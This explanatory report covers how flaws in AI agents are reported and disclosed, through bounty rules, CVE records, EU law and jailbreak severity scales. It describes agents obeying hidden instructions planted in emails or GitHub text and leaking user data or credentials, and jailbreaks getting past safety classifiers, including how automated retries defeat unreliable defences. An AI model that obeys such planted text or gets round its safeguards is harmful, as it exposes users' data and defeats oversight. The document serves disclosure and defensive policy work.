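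Whether an attack meets a 50% rule also depends on whether success is measured per attempt or per victim. An attack that works in 8% of attempts has a 53% chance of working at least once in nine independent attempts on the same agent. It would therefore pass the rule if success were measured per victim after nine emails, even though it fails per attempt.

A fixed success-rate threshold may also exclude more findings as models improve. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues found against GPT-5 worked in only about 5% of individual attempts. Some attacks on newer models may still be reliable in particular situations, but a researcher who finds a serious weakness in a well-defended agent will often have a low success rate to report. The researcher could spend another month refining the text until it meets the threshold, but that would make the attack more effective and delay the report to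 the vendor by a month.

OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, and it can move reports between its two bounties. But a researcher has to decide whether to start work without knowing how OpenAI will use these options.

A bounty can encourage reliable demonstrations without requiring a minimum success rate. OpenAI's security bounty multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports. OpenAI values a reliable demonstration because it isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. Microsoft pays $30,000 for a critical code-injection flaw if the report is high-quality and $10,000 if it is low-quality. Either company could likewise pay less for a hijack that works 8% of the time than for one that works 80% of the time, provided both do the same damage.

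### Reporting a rate

A researcher can also report the success rate and let the vendor weigh it against the possible damage. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre, Appel and 32 colleagues, proposes a standard AI flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the behaviour violates. For flaws in a model's output, the paper recommends adding statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

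tianpan.co suggests similar rules for bounties, with at least 20 trials. For an attack on an agent, a useful report would contain:

- the product and model version, as exactly as the researcher can establish them, and the dates of the trials;
- the settings, including the temperature if the researcher can see it, and any confirmation steps that were on or off;
- the tools and permissions the agent had;
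- the planted material, the user's request and everything else the agent read;
- the number of trials, including failures, and the rule for counting a success;
- the number of successes, with a full log of at least one.

Suppose a researcher reports 12 successes in 50 trials, or 24%. If that is the true rate, an engineer who repeats the test 20 times has only a 0.4% chance of seeing no successes. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 14%, but even then the chance of 20 failures in a row is about 5%. An engineer who saw 20 failures would therefore have good reason to check for a difference in the set-up or a change to the model. Without a stated rate, the engineer would have little basis for judging whether 20 failures were unusual.

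A log can show that an attack worked on a particular occasion, which repeating the attack can't do. Agents usually run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor may already have a record that a researcher couldn't easily fake. Microsoft asks for the conversation's identifier in reports about Copilot, which should let its engineers look up what happened. Brown and Jaycox wrote in 2024 that Google would look for safe ways to gather the data needed to reproduce AI bugs while protecting users' privacy. A record of one success doesn't show how often the attack works.

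Organisers at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference, tried a version of statistical reporting in August 2024 (McGregor et al., *To Err Is AI*). They invited people to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 495 took part. Participants had to support each claimed flaw with an evaluation of the model's behaviour, because a single bad answer from a stochastic model is weak evidence of a general problem. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether each submission justified a change to the model's documentation, and paid for those that did.

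McGregor and colleagues drew lessons about how to run the reporting process, what a report should contain and whom a vendor needs to judge it. The contest also suggests a way to define a flaw in a product that is supposed to do almost anything. If the vendor documents what the model is for and where it is unreliable, a researcher can measure how far the model's behaviour differs from the documentation. Correcting the documentation helps people who are deciding whether to use a model, but it wouldn't help someone whose agent has already sent their files to a stranger.

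Some databases grade reports by the strength of their evidence. AVID's *Database*, a public collection of failures in general-purpose AI systems, uses four grades:

| Grade | Evidence required | What it might mean for a planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgement from one or a few samples | The agent obeyed it once |
| Advisory | A qualitative judgement from multiple incidents | Several people saw agents obey it |
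| Measurement | Data and a metric | The agent obeyed it in 12 of 50 trials |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | The rate was above a limit set in advance |

These grades let a researcher publish an early finding without overstating it, and others can add trials later. OpenAI's rule would accept only something like a Detection, with the limit at 50%.

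AVID's grades describe the evidence for a flaw, not its severity. One flaw in the coding tool Cursor let attackers use a planted instruction to write files on the user's computer, and AVID lists it as an Advisory. Dozens of jailbreaks have a higher grade, Measurement, because someone tested them systematically. A vendor that ranked its repairs by grade alone would often put a jailbreak ahead of an attack that could take over a customer's machine.

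AVID also distinguishes a report, which covers one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. Its current release has no new vulnerability records because the definition of an AI vulnerability is "still evolving". For now, AVID is concentrating on the evidence in individual reports.

### Do bounties reduce harm?

Bounties lead to some repairs. In the first year of Google's bounty for generative AI, researchers sent more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make changes. Brown and Jaycox say the proportion was similar for Google's bounties overall.

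This is useful evidence that reports about AI can be worthwhile despite its randomness, since they led to changes about as often as reports on ordinary software. But Google had excluded jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't cover the flaws that are hardest to fix. The figures also don't show how serious the repaired flaws were or whether attackers soon found a way around the changes.

Piao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. That research covered conventional software and measured reports and costs, not the number of successful attacks, which is what users care about.

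Bounty payouts are a poor measure of harm. Google awarded more than $17 million across all its bounties in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. The total in Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* includes more than $400,000 from one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo, where researchers filed over 70 reports. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a recent year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase to a wider scope. OpenAI more than quadrupled the average midpoint of its reward ranges for serious findings, so its total would rise even if researchers found no more flaws than before. Larger totals could mean that products are getting safer, that they contain more flaws, or that companies are paying more for each one.

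Bounties may also miss much of the harm that people report. Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents involving AI vendors and found that most concerned unsafe content. Disclosure policies concentrate on technical weaknesses such as data leaks. The mismatch may partly reflect what journalists and users notice, since someone whose agent leaked a file may never find out. But a bounty that excludes harmful content can't do much about the unsafe-content incidents. The NCSC and AISI caution that a programme for reporting bypasses doesn't automatically make a model safer.

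After accepting a report, a vendor could search any earlier traffic it has kept for the same trick and count how many real attackers had used it. This would help to estimate p, the chance that attackers find a flaw independently, which Rescorla could only guess at for ordinary software. If attackers were often using a trick before any researcher reported it, a report would probably protect people. The vendor would have a reason to spend the bounty money on something else if this almost never happened. The search would need strict privacy rules because it would involve users' emails and files, and it would miss attacks that the vendor didn't recognise or had no record of.

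## What does a CVE record add for an AI agent?

When a vendor pays a researcher a bounty for reporting a flaw, its customers may not hear about it. With ordinary software, customers usually learn of a flaw from a public advisory and a CVE record.

### From a record to an alert

Organisations that may issue CVE identifiers are called numbering authorities. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, and others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, give the authority closest to the product, usually the vendor, the first chance to number a flaw. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to number it, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether a vulnerability exists.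 If it decides one does, it directs another authority to issue the identifier.

Under the CVE rules, a record must name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it and link to public information about it. The record should also list fixed versions. A severity score is optional.

Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) is a CVE record for an AI agent, and it works much as the CVE system's designers intended. It covers all versions before 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Security teams run scanners that compare the software on their machines with such records. A scanner can raise an alert when it finds version 0.39.0 and clear it once somebody installs 0.39.1. Within sixteen minutes of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added its assessment that there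 was no known exploitation, that criminals could automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control.

CISA also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and federal agencies must fix them by a deadline. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly newsletter on disclosure rules, CISA added a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint on 1 July 2026 and gave agencies until 4 July. Microsoft had released the patch in May.

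The details in a CVE record increasingly depend on whoever issues it. NIST, the US standards agency, used to add information to most records. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* reports that since April 2026, NIST has scheduled that work only for flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses, or in software officially classed as critical. Flaws in an agent popular with small companies might fall into none of those groups.

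### What the rules require for AI

The CVE Program's rules address AI in a single sentence, under which numbering authorities must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis of the type of technology, including AI. So a vendor can't reject a report merely because the product contains a language model.

The definition of a vulnerability doesn't exclude stochastic systems either. It covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions or behaviour that allow a security policy to be violated. The authority needs "reasonable evidence", which a measured success rate could supply. It should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so an attack that works on one run in ten and has no permanent fix can qualify for an identifier.

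Another rule, which the CVE Program clarified in August, excludes some findings about agents. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. An email that gets past an injection detector normally wouldn't count if nothing else happened. If the email then made the agent send the user's files to a stranger, the theft would be a security impact in its own right.

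The CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, discussed a draft playbook on AI products in October 2025. The working group behind it wanted to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should receive identifiers, and stressed that most problems arise in applications, not models. Similarly, NVIDIA holds that when an attacker copies a model by querying it, the model is performing normally and the weakness is in the application's control over who may query the model and how much it reveals.

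A separate pilot, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, would let leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities that their AI systems discover. The companies have to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate it. The pilot doesn't set a standard for how reproducible an attack on a stochastic agent would have to be.

### EchoLeak, a record with nothing to install

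Security researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send a user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material, even if the user had never opened it. The instructions could then make Copilot disclose private information.

Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in April 2025 and released the record on 11 June. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) carries a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. By then, Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw on its own servers. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything, that it knew of no exploitation, and that it had issued the CVE for transparency.

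The record still helped in some ways. Customers learned that Copilot had been able to leak their data, which might affect what they let it read. Researchers and journalists could refer to EchoLeak without confusing it with other attacks on Copilot. And Microsoft had publicly classed a prompt injection in a hosted assistant as a critical vulnerability, with a score of 9.3.

A scanner couldn't do much with the record, though, because the entry for the affected version is a dash, which leaves no version number to compare. On 16 November 2026, seventeen months after Microsoft announced the repair, an automated forecast still put the chance that attackers would try EchoLeak in the next 30 days at 7%. A company that prioritized its work by that forecast could end up worrying about a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed and that the company couldn't fix itself.

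Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, a later record for the same product, has the same transparency notice and a very similar description, in which an attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. An outsider couldn't tell from the two descriptions whether Microsoft had found a new way for data to leave or someone had bypassed the EchoLeak fix. These possibilities have quite different implications for the argument about lasting fixes.

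OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to those on its servers. It excludes jailbreaks, and its policy applies to flaws that outsiders report. The resignation-letter attack on Atlas came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, so it wouldn't have qualified. Even if an outsider had reported it, OpenAI would probably have treated a fix by retraining as a server-side matter. Because Microsoft assigns CVEs to a kind of flaw that OpenAI generally doesn't, the number of CVEs for each company's agents is a poor guide to which are safer.

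### Three hijacked agents without a record

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects. Its Actions service runs programs automatically in response to events such as a proposed change or a bug report. Some projects use Actions to run AI agents, which may hold a key to a paid AI service and a token that gives access to the project. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so an agent may read a stranger's text while it holds those credentials.

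*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) described how planted text could make three agents reveal their credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan found the weakness in Anthropic's agent first and confirmed the others with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. All three vendors accepted the reports and paid, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. But *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that none of them had issued a CVE or a public advisory when it came out in April 2026.

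Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly "pinned to a vulnerable version". Pinning means telling GitHub to use one exact version of a tool. Careful teams do it to keep malicious updates out of their projects, but it also keeps out fixes until someone changes the version, often because of an alert. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that scanners had no CVE to flag and security teams had no advisory to track.

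Users who had pinned an old version also missed a reason to replace their keys. Upgrading doesn't help someone whose key an attacker already has. They couldn't count on noticing the theft either, because an attacker could change the text back to something innocent and delete the agent's reply.

The vendors didn't answer Lyons's questions, so this account of their position relies on their documentation and their replies to Guan. Anthropic said its tool wasn't designed to withstand prompt injection. It updated the documentation to tell users to run the tool only on changes from people they trust, and to require approval before it runs on outsiders' changes. GitHub first called the Copilot report a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then later described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was working to reduce.

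The CVE rules partly support these arguments. An authority may decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting isn't a vulnerability, and it shouldn't count a risk as one if an authorised user created it by changing a safe default. By default, GitHub doesn't give credentials to programs that run on changes from outsiders' copies of a project, so some of the exposed projects must have turned that protection off.

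However, Anthropic rated the flaw critical, raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4 after Guan showed that it could leak credentials, and wrote the new guidance after receiving the report. The CVE Program says authorities should disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor need to act. Anthropic's documentation met the second condition by asking users to change a setting. The case for a record therefore seems strong for Anthropic's and Google's tools, because users run particular versions of them. It is weaker for Copilot Agent, because it runs on GitHub's infrastructure, where GitHub can change the defences for everyone.

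But a record wouldn't have been easy to write. Anthropic's fix blocked one command used in the attack, and Guan says another command achieves the same thing. Google added warnings to the model's instructions and left its tools unchanged. If either company had marked its new version "unaffected", users would have upgraded and thought they were safe. An accurate record would have listed the new version as affected too and recommended removing the agent's unnecessary tools and credentials.

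Google did publish an advisory for the same two Gemini tools nine days after Guan's post. The advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), announced stricter rules about which folders Gemini CLI trusts and which tools it may use. The CVE record, which lists 0.39.1 as the fixed version, followed two months later. It credits other researchers and concerns a malicious configuration file, so it doesn't cover Guan's attack, although it would have prompted many users to upgrade. That summer, Novee Security reported further attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex through public GitHub issues (SC Media, *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*), so this route into the agents was evidently still open.

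### Filling in the form

The Gemini and EchoLeak records contain the same items, but those items are much more useful for software that customers install:

| Item | Gemini CLI | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Affected versions | Before 0.39.1, and before 0.1.22 for the Action | A dash |
| Weakness type | Improper input validation | Injection, in general |
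| Severity | 10 | 9.3 |
| What users should do | Install the latest version | Nothing |

Harness code generally fits the format of a CVE record. In August 2026, Amazon disclosed that a crafted prompt could bypass the step where one of its agent tools asks a person for consent. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427* and other listings in that database, includes advice to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Connectors fit too, and The Next Web counts three CVEs for Anthropic's connector to Git, which manages versions of code.

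CVE records can also cover default permissions, though these are a harder case. Under the CVE rules, authorities should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially when they are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. Amazon's AgentCore once gave agents broader default permissions than they needed. A CVE record could have named the service, the old default and the date it changed, so owners of older agents would have known to check their settings.

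The form fits a hosted model much less well. A record can use dates instead of version numbers, so Microsoft could in principle write that Copilot was affected until a certain date. But an outsider can't determine that date if the vendor changes the model without announcing it, and a customer can't go back to the old model to check.

The status field in a CVE record also can't show partial improvement, because it only lists a product as affected, unaffected or unknown. GPT-5.6 resists far more attacks than GPT-5.1 did, but some still work, so a record would have to mark both as affected. The rules let an authority issue a new identifier for the insecurity that remains after an incomplete fix. If this rule were applied to retraining, every model release could lead to a new CVE.

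### Severity when obedience varies

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives EchoLeak a score of 7.5, well below Microsoft's 9.3. Both scores use the same version of CVSS and the same ratings for how easy the attack is, but different ratings for its consequences. Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. The lower score is based only on the attacker being able to read data. The scores can differ in this way without anyone being wrong about the facts, because it isn't obvious where the component ends when an assistant can search a person's mail, files and calendar.

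Scorers also treat chance differently. Microsoft set EchoLeak's attack complexity to low, the value for attacks that succeed repeatably. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists high complexity for an injection flaw in OpenHuman, an agent that works through a user's connected accounts. It includes the unpredictability of whether the model will follow injected instructions among the practical limits on the attack. That flaw scores 8.7, but would have scored 10 with low complexity. With high complexity, EchoLeak's score would have fallen from 9.3 to 7.5.

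OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, has been developing a score meant for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its version 0.5, from 2025, starts from the ordinary CVSS score and adds a measure of how much the agent's own abilities could amplify the damage. A reviewer rates ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, its use of tools and its non-determinism, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings add up to a total A between 0 and 10. The final score is:

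AIVSS = (CVSS + A) / 2 × T

T is a multiplier that depends on how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, and is at most 1. Suppose a reviewer gives Copilot a total of 6 and takes T as 1. With Microsoft's CVSS score, EchoLeak gets:

(9.3 + 6) / 2 × 1 = 7.65

The same flaw in an agent that could also approve payments unsupervised and change its own settings might have a total of 9, for a score of 9.15. The distinction is useful because the second agent could do much more harm, a difference that CVSS only partly captures.

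But because of the averaging, AIVSS is higher than CVSS only when the agent's total exceeds the CVSS score. A serious flaw in a moderately capable agent therefore looks less urgent under AIVSS than under CVSS. A team that used AIVSS for its agents and CVSS for everything else could rank EchoLeak below a less serious flaw in a printer.

AIVSS and CVSS also treat randomness in opposite ways. AIVSS adds half a point for a fully non-deterministic agent, because its behaviour is harder to predict and control, while CVSS lowers the score of an attack that the attacker can't repeat at will. Both choices are defensible, but neither score includes the success rate, so that has to go in the text of the advisory.

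### One technique, many products

Guan's attacks followed the same pattern in three products, and Guan expects it to work on agents connected to workplace chat, email and other services. The CVE rules decide how many identifiers such a pattern should get by asking what the products have in common:

- If they share the vulnerable code, they share one identifier.
- If they use the same function and could use it securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own.
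- If there is no secure way to use that function, one identifier covers them all.

Agents could plausibly fall under either of the last two rules. A review agent with no access to valuable credentials can read a stranger's text without leaking them, so there is a secure way to do the task and each vendor should have its own CVE. But if the function is defined as telling a user's instructions from a stranger's, no current model performs it reliably. A single CVE for that would apply to almost every agent on sale, and a scanner would flag all of them permanently. Separate records are more useful to the people who have to make repairs.

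CVE records don't identify the technique that attacks share, except perhaps through the weakness type. The industry's catalogue of weakness types has an entry for prompt injection, number 1427, and the Amazon record uses it, as does one for GitLab, another site for storing code. But Microsoft put EchoLeak under a general entry for injection and described its later Copilot flaw as command injection. Someone who searched for entry 1427 to see how often attackers hijack agents would miss both. CVE also has no natural place to record a shared technique, such as the Gray Swan contest template that worked on nine models.

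### Flaws that break no security rule

Some agent failures shouldn't get a CVE, because they have no security impact. For example, a recruiting agent might rank applicants lower when their CVs mention a disability, with no attacker involved. An applicant who discovered this would have a serious complaint but no established way to file it.

In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a parallel system for such cases, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The vendor first publishes an extended model card, which states what the model is for and how it should behave. A researcher then reports evidence that the model departs from that description, and an automated process helps verify it. An independent panel settles disagreements between the vendor and the researcher. The scope can grow as people discover uses and failures that the vendor hadn't considered. The DEF CON contest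 on the OLMo model tried out much of this later that year.

As in that contest, a researcher can rely on statistics, for example by showing that the recruiting agent ranks otherwise identical applications differently in 30% of trials. The proposal also gives an outsider somewhere to appeal. Guan had nowhere to appeal when GitHub first closed the Copilot report, and had to persuade GitHub's staff.

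A flaw report relies heavily on the model card, though. A vendor that promises little can rarely fall short, and a general-purpose agent is hard to describe precisely. A flaw report also wouldn't trigger a scanner alert or a federal deadline. For a leak like EchoLeak, it would be useful alongside a CVE but inadequate on its own.

### Europe's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities

Vendors choose whether to join the CVE Program, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy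 becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

The Act's definitions cover many AI agents, though it doesn't single them out. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" seems to cover an agent that obeys a stranger's email only on some runs. A product includes any remote processing that it needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. The Act would therefore normally cover a coding agent or browser that people install, probably together with the vendor's own model on a remote server. An agent that people use only through a website is more likely to fall outside the Act and under separate EU rules for service providers. Free open-source tools that nobody supplies commercially are largely exempt.

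The duty to report begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Guan's demonstrations would not have triggered it, and neither would EchoLeak, since Microsoft knew of no exploitation. If criminals had used Guan's technique against a company's pinned copy of a covered product, the vendor would have had to tell that company once it found out. Until it found out, the vendor could have handled the report as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did without breaching the Act.

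## How should a bypass with no final fix be disclosed?

A vendor that hears about a flaw privately usually decides how serious it is and when to tell anyone else. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement of a jailbreak that researchers at another company had found in Claude Fable 5.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, which are smaller models that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

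Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past those classifiers. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says whether Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first.

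Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

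Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier succeeds over 99% of the time against that specific technique, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

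Anthropic doesn't present this as a final fix. It thinks that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it expects people to find more jailbreaks in Fable 5.

### How serious was Amazon's finding?

The government treated it as a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

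On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a bypass, and that recalling products over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

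Anthropic's later account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

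The administration and Anthropic seem to have been measuring different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Someone who applies that standard will worry about any bypass of the safeguards on a Mythos-level model, regardless of what it has allowed so far, whereas Anthropic looked at what the bypass had allowed. A narrow bypass is some evidence that a wider one exists, but weak evidence if every model has narrow ones.

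Outside testing could support either side. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, and readers could find them either alarming or reassuring.

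CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement doesn't settle who was right about the severity.

Scales for rating jailbreaks existed. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, describes a severity score from 0 to 10. But developers and governments had not agreed on a scale. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no common standard for deciding which findings were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

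### Four axes and a floor

Anthropic's answer was a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
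| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, graders can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for instance when a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time.

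Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious on the scale. A jailbreak that makes a model do exactly the same thing today is rated zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0 by this method, since eight other models could write the same demonstration. The scale therefore favours Anthropic's side of the June argument, which is unsurprising given who drafted it. It is still a sensible way to measure how much danger a jailbreak adds, because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from Fable 5.

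But a jailbreak's score depends on which existing tools it is compared with. Suppose five companies have models that will all write the same dangerous program once jailbroken. If each company may count the other four models as existing tools, all five jailbreaks score zero and no company has to hurry, although an attacker could use any of them. The comparison is fair only with tools that help without a jailbreak, which is how Anthropic described the other models in its June statement.

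The fourth axis, discoverability, depends on disclosure. A jailbreak that one trusted researcher keeps secret scores 0, and it gets the full score as soon as the researcher posts it online. So a developer can't cite a low level as proof that publication would be harmless, because secrecy may be keeping the level low.

The scale covers only offensive hacking in which the user is the adversary. It doesn't cover the email that made OpenAI's agent resign on its user's behalf, because the sender gained no hacking skill.

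### What happens to an attack that usually fails?

Unreliability can lower a CJS score in two ways. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores low on ease of weaponization. One that produces many outputs but only a few that work also loses points on capability gain, because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the good ones.

The second deduction makes sense as long as checking the outputs takes an expert. Exploits sometimes don't need an expert to check them, because a program can run each candidate against a copy of the target and detect which one works.

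The first deduction is harder to justify. Anthropic defines the axis by human effort, but retries can be automated. If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, a script that makes 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. The deduction may still be justified, but only where someone is monitoring for retries. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and an account that fails 199 times is easier to catch than one that succeeds immediately.

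FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards of AI models, measures the difficulty in money instead. Its benchmark, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price can account for chance without a separate rule. At ten cents a try, the 2% jailbreak costs five dollars per success on average. Few people would call that a serious obstacle, but describing the jailbreak as needing "many retries" makes it sound like one.

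Under Anthropic's draft, graders may raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is unreliable.

### Who does the grading?

For now, developers grade reports about their own models. Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks that researchers submit for Fable 5, and it plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, object to this arrangement across the industry in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They argue that a developer has a reason to understate severity, because it likes to advertise how well its models withstand outside attack. Grading criteria are often secret and vary from company to company, so one developer may treat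 a jailbreak as an emergency while another considers it minor.

They welcome the CJS scale and want other developers to adopt it. They also want an appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics. The CJS floor is a weaker protection because it stops a developer from lowering the total but not from choosing low scores on the four axes.

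CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's but include whether the jailbreak lasts for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task, which matters particularly for agents. A government grader has no product to protect, but the same government had just shut down a model over a finding that its maker considered trivial, so developers may want some say in the criteria.

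In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put forward the latest proposal, a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the CJS axes.

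### When, and how much, to publish

Under the older norm of coordinated disclosure, a researcher publishes within a few months and can warn other affected companies before then. The deadline works because vendors can usually finish a patch in time and know that the details will come out even if they do nothing.

A vendor may respond to a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic had a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks. But variants may still work, and anyone with the exact prompts has a head start on finding them, so not everything is safe to publish on day 90. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose dividing the report. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but the researcher could describe the work in general terms once the developer had deployed a fix or a set period had run out.

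A second norm is to publish at once. Michael Bargury argued for doing this with prompt injections because customers need to see the risk. His argument is much stronger for injections than for jailbreaks. Someone who reads that a planted email can hijack their assistant can remove its access to their mailbox. But if a jailbreak gets a model to help build a biological weapon, the likely victims have no comparable way to protect themselves, and attackers are best placed to use the disclosure.

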